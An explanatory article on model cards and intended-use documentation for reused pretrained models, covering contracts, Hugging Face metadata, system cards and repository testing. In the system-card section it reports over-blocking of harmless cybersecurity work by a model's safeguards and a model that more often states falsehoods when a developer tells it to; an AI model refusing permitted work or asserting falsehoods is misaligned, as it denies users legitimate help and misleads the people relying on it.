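# Model cards and intended-use specifications for reusing pretrained machine-learning models

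## Why people reuse models they cannot read

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that a person or organisation has trained and released for others to use or adapt. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training a large model takes more computing power than most organisations can afford, and reuse saves them that cost. But nobody can tell from the weights what a model is suited for, so users depend on what the publisher wrote about it, mainly in the model card, a short document released with the model that states its intended use, evaluation results, data and limitations.

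Most reuse happens through model repositories, sites that host models' files and documentation for download. The largest is Hugging Face. It held 63,182 models in August 2022, when Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) copied the whole repository for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted 2,942,466 public models, of which 97,940, or about 3 per cent, had more than 100 downloads. Publishers added 100,576 models in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025.

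According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, 1.5 per cent of the repository's models account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, and 85.6 per cent have fewer than 200 downloads over their lifetime. The other 14 per cent or so have at least 200. Erfan and colleagues found only 3 per cent with more than 100, probably because they counted only recent downloads. By either measure, a search of the repository returns many models that hardly anyone has tried.

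People reuse models mostly for practical reasons. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers who publish on Hugging Face. Three reused models because they lacked the computing resources to train their own, and five mentioned how easily they could try out a hosted model. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) makes the same case for startups, universities and public institutions, and says more than 200,000 companies are on the platform. Huang runs the chip maker that agreed in September 2026 to buy the site, so he has a reason to promote it, but the engineers' answers are consistent with his account.

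Few users leave a pretrained model unchanged. Most of the engineers that Jiang and colleagues interviewed fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on new data, changing its weights and behaviour. *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) explains why this takes little computation. The early layers of a neural network tend to learn general features of the training data, while the later layers learn the particular task. A user can therefore freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few, which leaves far fewer weights to learn. Within a year of the release of BERT, a language model from Google, others had adapted it for clinical medicine, scientific papers and patent law.

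### Three candidates for one job

Suppose a small firm wants software that sorts customer messages into satisfied and dissatisfied, so that staff see the complaints first. It has no machine-learning team and no budget for training a model. Text classification is among the most common tasks on Hugging Face, and a search brings up many ready-made classifiers. Three of them show how much the documentation varies.

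The best documented of the three is Hugging Face's own *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*. It is a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. In one version of the card, Hugging Face reports an accuracy of 91.3 per cent, against 92.7 for the full-sized BERT, and gives the training settings. It also reports a fault. For the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY", the model gives a positive label a probability of 0.89 when the country is France and 0.08 when it is Afghanistan, though neither sentence expresses an opinion.

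The second candidate, *my-sentiment-model*, is a fine-tuned version of the first. The user shahd882 published this classifier, which has 67 million weights, with an empty card. The page around the card lists the language as English, the licence as Apache 2.0, and the training data as a dataset by the same user. The dataset's name suggests that it contains film reviews from IMDb. The firm cannot tell whether the further training removed the fault with country names or made it worse.

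A third publisher, Whoawaisahmad, describes *my-sentiment-analyzer* in one line and gives a table of scores, including an accuracy of 0.877. The tag "imdb" again points to film reviews. The firm can see the accuracy figure but not how the publisher arrived at it.

The firm could run all three models on its messages within minutes, and each would return a score that looks reliable. The firm would still need to know whether the score means anything for complaints about late parcels.

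### What the download contains

Jiang and colleagues list code, dependencies, documentation, a licence and a version number as the parts of an ordinary software package. A complete model package has all of these, plus the weights, the architecture (the arrangement of layers that contain the weights), a dataset, and measures such as accuracy and speed. Many publishers leave some of these parts out.

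A developer rarely downloads everything published with a model. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, a widely used programming library for running pretrained models. The *Transformers documentation* explains that a single command downloads a model's configuration, its weights and the files for preparing the input. For text, those files include the vocabulary the software uses to split a message into pieces and turn them into numbers. The model card is not among the files listed. A developer can get a model working without opening its card, which may be why Hugging Face now offers a prompt for AI coding assistants that includes an instruction to read the card of every model they use.

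The weights usually come in a format called safetensors. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of numbers by name, with its number type, dimensions and position in the file, and the numbers fill the rest of the file. For the firm's second candidate, they come to 67 million values of four bytes each, or about 270 megabytes. The format is deliberately bare. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes it as a replacement for an older format that could run hidden code on the user's machine. The header can include an entry for free text, but it has no field for the task, the people whose language the publisher tested or the cases in which the model fails.

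Together, the weights, configuration and vocabulary determine the model's output for every message that anyone could type. The model computes each output through millions of multiplications, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "treat a refund request as a complaint". The firm can therefore compute the answer to any one message and still have no general description of the answers.

Some of what the firm wants to know is not in the weights. They don't record which messages the publisher tested or who wrote them, and two identical files could have entirely different test histories. The model's purpose is also a human decision. A two-class model produces two numbers, and someone has to declare that the second one means "satisfied". Known failures do follow from the weights, but a user can find them only by running the right inputs, which the publisher may have taken months to identify.

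The configuration file helps a little. It normally lists the class names and often sets a maximum input length. If publishers omit the names, however, the software fills in LABEL_0, LABEL_1 and so on. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *I trained, evaluate, and saved my model*, a developer finds these placeholders in their own model and asks how to recover the real names. Someone who didn't train the model may have no way to recover them. One published classifier on Hugging Face has more than two dozen categories, and its configuration identifies them only by number.

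A written description can also be wrong. Microsoft lists the firm's first candidate in its catalogue as *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english* and states that it can be used for topic classification. A firm that believed this might expect the model to separate billing questions from delivery questions, but its only two classes are positive and negative.

### Trying the model on one's own messages

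The obvious remedy is to test the models. The engineers whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed routinely download a few candidates, fine-tune them, run them on their own task and compare the results. In its card for the first candidate, Hugging Face also urges users to test the model on their own use case.

A test of this kind measures how well the model does on this firm's messages, which no publisher can do. Suppose staff label 200 past messages by hand and the model's labels match theirs on 180. Its measured accuracy is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about four points either way, provided the 200 are a random sample of the messages the firm will go on receiving. The test takes an afternoon and gives good evidence for choosing between three free models.

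The firm's test is much weaker evidence about rare cases. If one message in fifty reports a dangerous fault in a product, the sample will contain about four such messages. A model that misreads half of all these messages still has a one-in-sixteen chance of getting all four right. A random sample also won't show how the model responds when only the name of a country changes. To test that, somebody has to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the name. The firm's test also covers last year's customers, so the result may no longer hold if the firm starts selling abroad next spring.

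Automated tools can widen the search for weaknesses. In *Report for distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, an account named giskard-bot posted the results of scanning the first candidate on the validation part of SST-2. The scan flagged 13 possible weaknesses. On texts of 51 to 61 characters, for example, the model's precision (the share of its positive labels that are correct) was 0.759, which is 15.5 per cent below its overall figure. A tool that cuts one dataset into many slices will find some gaps by chance, so a finding like this needs further checking. The finding is also specific to film reviews, because they were the only data the tool was given.

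### What a contract would look like

Programmers have long had a way to reuse code without reading it. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) traces it to Tony Hoare and Bertrand Meyer. In 1969, Hoare proposed describing a program by a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the output will then satisfy. Meyer later brought the idea into everyday software development under the name "contract".

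A square-root function is a simple case. Its precondition is that the input x is a number no smaller than zero. Its postcondition is that the result r is also no smaller than zero and that r squared equals x, up to a stated rounding error. A programmer who knows these two conditions can use the function without knowing how it works. The guarantee covers every valid input, including numbers nobody has tried, but not invalid inputs such as −4. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) states the requirement formally: for all inputs, if the input satisfies the precondition, then the input and output together must satisfy the postcondition.

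It is hard to make claims about a learned classifier that hold for all inputs. Hugging Face knows that its model labelled 91.3 per cent of a particular set of film-review sentences correctly. Because this figure is an average over a sample, it does not show for certain how the model will label any single sentence, and it applies to other sentences only so far as they resemble those in the sample.

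The precondition is even harder to write. A computer can instantly check whether an input is "a number no smaller than zero". For the firm's first candidate, the condition would be something like "an English sentence of the kind found in film reviews", which has no agreed test. The message "Third kettle this year, fantastic" is in English, short and easy to process, but whether it is a valid input depends on whether the training data contained enough similar sarcasm.

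*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposes writing down some of the missing conditions as partial specifications. An input that meets a sufficient condition definitely belongs to a class, and an input that fails a necessary condition definitely does not. For example, the firm could require that any message containing "I wish to make a complaint" be classed as dissatisfied. Such rules would not cover most messages, and the firm wants a learned model to handle the rest. If it could state the conditions for every message, it could program them directly.

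Researchers have adapted the contract in other ways that give up part of its original guarantee. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) introduces a language for conditions that relate several inputs to one another. For the film sentence, the precondition would be that two sentences differ only in the country they name, and the postcondition would be that the model gives both the same label. Nobody has to define a valid sentence in general, and the model fails this test by Hugging Face's own figures. Passing it would establish only that the model gave matching labels to the pairs tried.

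*MLGuard* (2023) proposes contracts that attach probabilities to preconditions on the input. The engineer decides in advance what the software should do when a check is, say, 55 per cent confident that an input violates a precondition. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (2026) includes contracts that test whether the training and test data have similar enough distributions. Such a test is close to what the firm needs, but it requires some record of the training data, and two of the firm's three candidates come with little more than a dataset's name.

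Other industries supply a document with parts that nobody can specify completely. An electronics datasheet gives the voltages and temperatures within which a component will work, and its performance as measured by the maker under stated conditions. The people who ran early collections of models asked contributors for much less. For the Caffe Model Zoo, which opened in 2014, researchers at Berkeley asked for a readme file with notes on the training data, modelling choices and licence. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", explicitly based on electronics datasheets, which would record why and how a dataset was collected and what it was fit for. In the same year a group at IBM proposed FactSheets, in which the supplier of an AI service would declare the service's purpose, performance, safety and security. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model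 cards, which applied the idea to single trained models. Later that year Varshney and colleagues compared model cards and FactSheets to nutrition labels and electronics parts sheets, and added that they knew of no wide use of either model cards or FactSheets.

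## The model card and what each section tells a user

Model cards grew out of errors that publishers had not reported. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made a disproportionate number of errors on darker-skinned women. Documentation at the time, if it existed, contained very little about performance, so buyers had no warning.

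In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a model should add a one- to two-page record that includes the model's intended use and a disaggregated evaluation, meaning results for separate groups or conditions, not just one average. Cards on Hugging Face are usually shorter, with a median of about 238 words according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

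### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues suggest nine sections for a model card. Many of the entries work like parts of a contract, although Mitchell and colleagues don't describe the card that way. Some are preconditions on the input and the setting, and others are postconditions on the output. The rest of the card is background.

| Section | What the publisher enters | The user's question | Role |
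|---|---|---|---|
| Model Details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address | Which model is this, and who made it? | Background |
| Intended Use | Primary uses, primary users, out-of-scope uses | Did the publisher make it for a job like mine? | Precondition |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may affect performance, and which of them the publisher tested | For whom, or in what conditions, might it work less well? | Precondition |
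| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, method of estimating uncertainty | What counts as an error? | Postcondition, except that the threshold is a precondition |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | Do the test examples resemble my inputs? | Precondition |
| Training Data | The same details where possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups in the data | What did the model learn from? | Background |
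| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | How often will it be wrong? | Postcondition |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | Whom could it hurt? | Background |
| Caveats and Recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests needed, advice on use | What remains untested? | Precondition |

The postconditions are only measurements on a sample, like the film-review classifier's accuracy. The preconditions are scattered across several sections, and some are easy to miss. For example, under Evaluation Data, a publisher might mention that it dropped all images without faces before the test. The error rates then don't cover such images, which matters to a developer whose camera often photographs an empty room.

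Some of the background in a model card is for people other than the model's users. Mitchell and colleagues also intended the cards for policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy.

The list was still in use as a template in 2026, when *What You Prompt is What You Get* proposed similar cards for prompts, the written instructions that people give to language models. The paper keeps six of the nine sections and adds four of its own.

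### Intended use

The publisher names the task and its scope under primary uses. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of plant recognition, which could cover plants worldwide or only those of the Pacific Northwest. A gardener in Spain would need to know which plants the model covers.

Publishers may define the intended use broadly or narrowly. If they built a model simply to label images, they should say so. This freedom suits general-purpose models, but a very broad entry rules out almost nothing. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card for one of Google DeepMind's large language models, lists the intended users as "users, developers, and enterprises" and includes coding and "enterprise workflows" among its sample uses. A small firm that wants to sort its customers' messages would learn from this only that Google has not ruled out that use.

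The entry on primary users records whether the publisher made the model for entertainment, for hobbyists or for businesses. Mitchell and colleagues include it because it gives users some idea of how well the model handles varied inputs. A publisher who made a model for hobbyists has probably not tested it on the blurred scans and half-finished sentences that a large company receives every day.

In the out-of-scope uses section, the publisher lists related tasks that people might wrongly try the model on and other technology they might confuse it with. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys and from the disclaimers in electronics datasheets. One of their sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Another restricts a model to black-and-white images and refers users with colour images to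 a different model from the same group.

Both examples come close to a programmer's precondition, because software can check them. A developer could count the tokens in each message and pass the short ones to a person. The 100-token minimum would rule out the model for the small firm, because few customers write that much about a kettle. The message "Third kettle this year, fantastic" has only five words.

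Other exclusions concern what people do with the output. Mitchell and colleagues rule out fully automated moderation in their card for a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. Checking a comment can't establish whether a human moderator will look at its score. The user has to arrange that review, and the publisher has no way of knowing whether it happened.

A use that is missing from the list is not thereby approved. Publishers can exclude only the mistakes they foresee.

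### What can change the results

Under Factors, the publisher lists what might make the model work better or worse. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three kinds: groups, instrumentation and environment.

Groups are usually people who share a characteristic such as age, gender or skin type. Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations of characteristics, and explain why with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges answered that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Separate figures for women and for Black people would have looked acceptable, and only a figure for Black women would have revealed the problem.

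Instrumentation covers the equipment that captures the input. A face detector may perform differently with another lens, another shutter speed or a portrait mode that blurs the background. Environment covers the surroundings. Face detection is often less accurate in poor light or humid air. Both factors also matter for models that have nothing to do with people. Google's *Model Cards*, an introductory web page, uses a classifier of dog breeds as its example. A user would want to know whether the classifier can handle dogs that are partly hidden, very far away or photographed from an odd angle.

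The publisher then lists the relevant factors, which could foreseeably affect performance, and the evaluation factors, for which the card contains results. If the two lists differ, the publisher should explain why. For example, skin type is relevant to face detection, but a publisher may have no test photographs labelled by skin type.

The difference between the lists of relevant and evaluated factors is one of the most useful things in a card for a user. If a factor is listed as relevant but not evaluated, the publisher has disclosed a gap, and users can try to test that factor themselves. If a factor appears on neither list, the user can't tell whether the publisher dismissed it or never considered it.

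### Reading the card of a smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a sample card for a model that detects whether the face in a photograph is smiling. The model's developers reused an existing model pretrained for face recognition, fine-tuning it for this task.

The intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to photographs, finding the smiling pictures in a collection, and describing images to blind people. The developers had younger audiences particularly in mind. They exclude emotion detection because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only whether a face looked as if it was smiling, not what the person felt.

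The card lists eight relevant factors (gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity) but has results only for gender and age. The test photographs come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. Other people guessed the gender and age labels from the celebrities' appearance. Mitchell and colleagues say they chose CelebA as a basic proof of concept.

A user needs the threshold to interpret the results. The model gives each face a score, and at a threshold of 0.5 the software labels a face as smiling if it scores 0.5 or higher. If a developer raises the threshold to 0.9, the software will label fewer unsmiling faces as smiling but miss more real smiles, and the published error rates will no longer apply.

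The card reports four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of all "smiling" labels that are wrong. The false omission rate is the share of all "not smiling" labels that are wrong. At the 0.5 threshold, all four lie between 0.04 and 0.14. (The card's own wording garbles the definitions of false discovery and false omission, though the discussion in the paper makes the meaning clear. Even a model example can contain a slip of this sort.)

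The breakdown by group is more informative than the range. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, so the model misses more of their smiles. Older men have a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, so the model is wrong unusually often when it labels an older man as smiling. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may not suit a diverse audience and is most useful where detecting a smile matters more than establishing that there is none. They suggest further fine-tuning on pictures of older men.

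Suppose a student society wants software to pick cheerful pictures from its party photographs. The card supports this because finding smiling photographs is an intended use, the people are young, and somebody will look through the selection before posting it. Missing a smile does little harm. But the card has no results by skin type, so the society can't rule out that the software will pass over its darker-skinned members more often. The society would be wise to check a few dozen pictures by hand.

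Suppose a care home wants to estimate from camera footage how content its residents are. The card contains several reasons not to use the model for this. Contentment is an emotion, and the developers excluded emotion detection from the intended uses. Many residents are older men, for whom a "smiling" label is least reliable, and the errors would make unhappy residents look happy. The pictures would also come from fixed cameras in ordinary rooms, and the card has no results for different cameras or lighting.

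The use for blind people is harder to judge. The publisher lists it as an intended use, but the published results are a reason for caution, because a blind person meets people of all ages and can't check the label by looking at the picture. A user should therefore read Intended Use together with Quantitative Analyses.

### Why a card belongs to one version

The toxicity classifier comes from Perspective API, a service developed in 2017 by the Google company Jigsaw. It estimates how likely people are to perceive a comment as toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive them out of a discussion. Its intended uses are helping human moderators and giving people feedback as they write.

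Mitchell and colleagues tested versions 1 and 5 of the toxicity classifier on artificial comments. They made the comments by inserting different words for groups of people into template sentences, some toxic and some harmless. For each word, they measured how well each version separated toxic comments from harmless ones. Real comments would have been a poor test because some groups attract far more abuse than others, and a model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse.

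Version 1 did badly on several words, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Some users had already complained about this. The Perspective team then worked to reduce the bias, and version 5 performed much more evenly across the words.

Both versions had the same developer, purpose and service name, so a user could easily have mistaken one version's results for the other's. Website operators who had version 5's results but were still running version 1 would have wrongly expected it to treat comments by gay users fairly. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call for an updated card with every release. They add that the Perspective team might have found the bias earlier if it had had to write a card before launch.

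Google now largely works this way. The index at Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has separate entries for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, dated between May and September 2026. But a separate card may contain little new information. The card for 3.7 Flash has new benchmark results and safety comparisons with 3.6 Flash, but it refers the reader to the 3.6 card for architecture, training data and acceptable usage. A user who wants to know which uses Google prohibits has to open both cards and trust that the older entry still applies.

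### What the card depends on

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of the person who writes it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, whether intentional or not.

A model card can have all nine sections and still leave out important results, because the publisher chooses the factors, the error rates, the threshold and the test data. If the smile detector's developers had reported results for men and for older people but not for older men, both figures would have been true, but the averages would have hidden the worst result. If they had reported only false negatives, readers would have learned that the model misses men's smiles, but not how often it detects smiles that aren't there.

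Mitchell and colleagues ask publishers to include test datasets that are open to third parties, so that other people can check the results by repeating the test. They also recommend testing on difficult cases as well as typical ones. For example, the publisher of a model meant for a workplace where the staff are much alike would also test it on children, elderly people and outsiders.

Ideally, a publisher would describe the training data as fully as the test data, but if it is proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement, Mitchell and colleagues accept basic details about the groups in the training data. In their toxicity card, for example, the training data is proprietary, and readers learn only that it includes comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, with labels from crowdworkers. Mitchell and colleagues also don't expect companies to reveal proprietary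 training techniques under Model Details. These concessions probably made the proposal easier for companies to accept, but they leave users unable to check for themselves how closely the training data resembled their own.

For these reasons Mitchell and colleagues present the card as one tool among many, alongside outside audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail) and better ways for users to report problems. They also assume that a careful review, which the card does not record, has already found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweigh its risks.

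### System cards for frontier models

Some companies now publish much of that review for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, often in a document called a system card. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) explains that the name changed because a model card documents a single model, while many risks arise from the whole system around it, including the data that goes in and the product that people use. The paper credits Meta with formalising the idea of a system card.

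Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, is more than 200 pages long. The two products have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations and has looser safeguards. Users could not learn from a card about the weights alone which requests will get an answer, so Anthropic notes which of the two products it used for each test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the next version in November.

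Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release. It covers the model's capabilities, its safeguards, the decisions about releasing it, and whether the model changes the company's overall assessment of risk. The tests fall into seven areas, including cybersecurity, alignment (broadly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and the model's welfare. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to help users decide whether a model suits a task, while much of Anthropic's document is about whether the company could safely release the model and with what protections.

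On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. High scores in a model card would ordinarily give biologists a reason to use the model, but these are part of the evidence that it might help someone make a known biological weapon. Anthropic therefore restricts what people can ask it.

A developer can still learn a good deal from the document, which includes results for coding, office work, healthcare questions and different languages. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models when a developer instructs it to state something false. It reports too that Fable 5.1's safeguards will block some harmless cybersecurity work, which matters to a company planning to build a security tool on that model.

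The system card's contents list has no section on intended use, and Anthropic refers readers to a separate Usage Policy for prohibited uses. The card's length is also a problem, particularly when much of the text carries over from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026) has covered many system cards, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, concentrates on what is new and finds no meaningful change in the summary of training.

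Google describes its model cards as "simple, structured overviews" and keeps them fairly short. For Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, it put the detailed assessment of misuse, safeguards and loss of control in a separate document of more than 90 pages, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A developer who only wants to know what inputs the model accepts does not need to read that report.

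## What repositories and laws require the documentation to contain

On Hugging Face, the model card is a text file named README.md, stored alongside the weights and displayed on the model's page. Publishers write it in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and links. The file can open with a header of metadata, the structured fields that software reads, followed by free text for human readers. Publishers can fill in either part without the other.

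### The metadata header

The header for CamemBERT, a French language model, has three entries: the language (`fr`), the licence (`mit`) and the training dataset (`oscar`). Hugging Face's *Building a model card* explains that the site uses these entries to identify CamemBERT as a French model with an MIT licence, trained on Oscar. Visitors can filter their searches by each entry. A search for French models will probably miss a model without a language entry, even if it is good at French.

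The field closest to a statement of intended use is `pipeline_tag`, which names a type of task such as text classification. Hugging Face uses it to filter searches and to choose the widget in which visitors can try the model. For models that run on the Transformers library, the site infers the task from the configuration file unless the publisher overrides it. An inferred tag identifies the kind of output the model produces, but it doesn't show that anyone has thought about what the output is good for. For example, the tag wouldn't distinguish the small firm's three candidates from a spam filter, because all of them are text classifiers.

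Other fields describe where a model came from and how to run it. The publisher lists the programming library the model needs under `library_name`. The site used to assume Transformers if a configuration file was the only clue, but it no longer does so for repositories created after August 2024. The publisher of a derivative model names the original under `base_model`. The site then works out whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, a merger of several models, a quantized copy (stored with less precise weights to save space) or an adapter (a small set of extra weights used with the original).

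A few entries change what visitors see. If a publisher adds `new_version` to an old model's header, the page links to the replacement, or to the latest version if the replacement also has a successor. The tag `not-for-all-audiences` makes visitors click through a warning before they see the card. Publishers can also invent tags, and they can tag a model "finance" without having tried it on a financial document.

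Hugging Face's *Repository Cards* lists the standard fields that its Python library supports. None of them is for out-of-scope uses, the groups of people in the tests or the maximum length of an input. Publishers may add other fields, but developers of search tools have no reason to include them. A program that relies on the standard fields therefore can't rule out a model for a job that its publisher has excluded in the card's text.

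### The template for the text

Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell released Hugging Face's template in 2022 with the company's *Model Card Guidebook*, after reviewing the many kinds of model documentation that had appeared since 2018. Mitchell was also lead author on the original proposal. The template covers most of the topics in that proposal's nine sections and adds practical items, including sample code, hardware requirements and the carbon emissions from training.

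The biggest change for users is in the section on uses. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides it into three parts:

- **Direct use** is what people can do with the model as they download it, without fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. For the film-review classifier, this would be labelling an English sentence as positive or negative.
- **Downstream use** is what people can do after fine-tuning the model or building it into a larger product. The small firm's complaint sorter belongs here, because other software would feed it messages and reorder the queue.
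- **Out-of-scope use** covers ways of using the model that will not work, and things that users ought not to do with it.

A use can be out of scope because the model performs poorly at it or because the use is ethically objectionable. A publisher needs test results to state that a classifier fails on sarcasm, but no test result would settle whether an employer ought to score its staff's mood from their emails, even though the classifier might do so accurately. If a card only lists exclusions, the user has to guess which kind each one is. The difference matters because fine-tuning can sometimes fix a technical failure but doesn't remove an ethical objection.

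Hugging Face marks the downstream-use section of a model card as optional, which is odd because most of the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed fine-tune the models they reuse. A publisher who skips this section describes the model for people who run it unchanged but doesn't tell anyone else whether it is a good starting point.

The template also distinguishes biases, risks and limitations. A bias is a stereotype or uneven performance across groups of people, a risk is a harm to society that the model might cause, and a limitation is a likely failure that users can do something about. Publishers are supposed to follow these with recommendations, and one example is to reduce an image's resolution before giving it to the model. A recommendation like this can be more useful to developers than general warnings because it tells them how to prepare their inputs.

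For the evaluation section, Hugging Face recommends disaggregated results but acknowledges that publishers mostly use the section for overall benchmark scores. The template doesn't mention the decision threshold, although the shorter outline in *Building a model card* includes it.

Filling in the whole template takes several kinds of expertise. Hugging Face names three roles: a developer, who knows how the training went; a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist, who can judge the effects on society; and a project organiser, who understands the model's overall purpose. One person may take on all three roles. A hobbyist working alone has to, and will probably find it much harder to describe the foreseeable harms than the training settings.

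Some researchers want the template to include more. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that models are often trained partly on other models' output, and that publishers rarely disclose this in a standard way. Users then can't tell whether a model's tendency to refuse certain requests came from its own publisher or from someone else's model. They propose a separate safety card that would record which models' output was used in training, the methods that shaped the model's behaviour, and the results of safety tests. They also object to vague warnings such as "may generate harmful content", which give no test procedure or observed failure that anyone could check.

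### What Hugging Face requires, suggests, fills in and checks

Hugging Face does not require publishers to include a model card. Those who write one can leave out any section, and every standard metadata field in Hugging Face's Python library is optional.

Hugging Face recommends much more than it requires. Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises publishers to enter the task, library, languages, licence, training datasets and any base model in the header. The text should explain what the model does, its intended uses, technical requirements, results, and known limitations and biases, and include code that users can copy and run. A button fills the README with the template's headings and placeholders, but the publisher still has to supply the information.

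Hugging Face also offers a tool that lets an AI coding agent handle the upload, the card and the metadata. An agent with access to the training code could probably report the settings more accurately than a tired developer, but it would still have to ask who the model was for.

Many programming libraries add some metadata automatically when a publisher uploads a model, and the site infers more from the files. If the card links to a research paper, the site creates a tag that leads to other models citing the same paper. A program can find these details in the files, but not the publisher's purpose or the model's failures on particular groups.

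The checks at upload are mostly about form. When a publisher uploads a card through the Python library, the library first checks it against the site's rules and reports an error if the card breaks them. The web form for metadata checks that the site recognises the task. Neither check would catch a publisher who entered English as the language of a Finnish model, since English is a valid entry.

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the site runs a virus scanner on every file each time someone changes the repository, and warns users if the scanner finds a file unsafe. Pickle, an older format for weights, is a particular worry because it can run hidden code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises people to load pickle files only from publishers they trust. Publishers can add a cryptographic signature, which guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe. Neither scanning nor signing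 tests accuracy, so a clean file may still contain a classifier that misreads half of a firm's complaints.

Benchmark scores are the only kind of content that Hugging Face can verify. Publishers put each score in a separate file, under a system that Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes as a work in progress. Publishers must give the dataset, the task within it and the value, and they can add the date, the source and notes on how they ran the test. There is no field for the unit. One of Hugging Face's own examples has a score of 20.90, which looks like a percentage, and another has 0.412, which looks like a fraction.

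Anyone can propose a score for someone else's model, and Hugging Face labels it "community" until someone merges it into the model's files. A "verified" badge means the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard testing program, and the result carries a cryptographic proof. The system accepts only datasets registered as benchmarks, and Hugging Face controls the list. A publisher who tested a complaint classifier on a private collection of complaints would have to report the result in the ordinary text, where nobody verifies it.

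### Repositories that run the model

Some specialist repositories test a model before they list it. Biologists use the BioImage Model Zoo to share models that analyse microscope images, for example by tracing the outlines of cells. Each model comes with a description file in the format set out in *Specifications for bioimage.io*, so that different image-analysis programs can read it.

According to Galaxy Project's *Contribute to the BioImage.IO models*, contributors to the BioImage Model Zoo must supply an example input and output with the model. The model must run in at least one of the zoo's compatible programs, and its description must be written for life scientists. An automated test checks the submission, and a maintainer then reviews it before it goes on the site. The zoo has since rebuilt its website. AI4Life's *Release of the New BioImage Model Zoo Website* announced that contributors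 now get test results during the upload and reviewers can edit submissions as well as approve them.

The main test is simple. The software feeds the example input to the model and compares every number in the result with the corresponding number in the contributor's example output. It can't insist on a perfect match, because different processors and drivers round numbers slightly differently. If the expected value is *t* and the model returns *y*, the software counts a mismatch when

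|*y* − *t*| > *a* + *r* × |*t*|

where *a* and *r* are both 0.001 unless the contributor changes them. By default, a model passes with up to 100 mismatches per million values. A contributor can raise this limit to 1,000.

In the *Core Compatibility Report* for a model called fearless-deer, one value out of 65,536 (about 15 per million) was outside the tolerance, and the model passed. In the report for zealous-snail, 7,494 values out of 3,932,160 were outside it. That is about 1,906 per million, nearly twice the most lenient limit, and the zoo's software gave the model the status "valid-format" instead of "passed". At one point in the image, the model returned 0.632 where the contributor's file had 0.642, and the default tolerance there is about 0.0016. The test computer had exactly the software packages that the contributor recommended, so the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the hardware.

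The software also tests models on images of different sizes. A contributor can declare a minimum size and a step. For example, a minimum of 32 pixels and a step of 16 would allow 32, 48, 64 and so on. In the example in *Get started*, the software runs a model called affable-shark on six combinations of image size and number of images. It has no expected outputs for these, so it can only confirm that the model runs.

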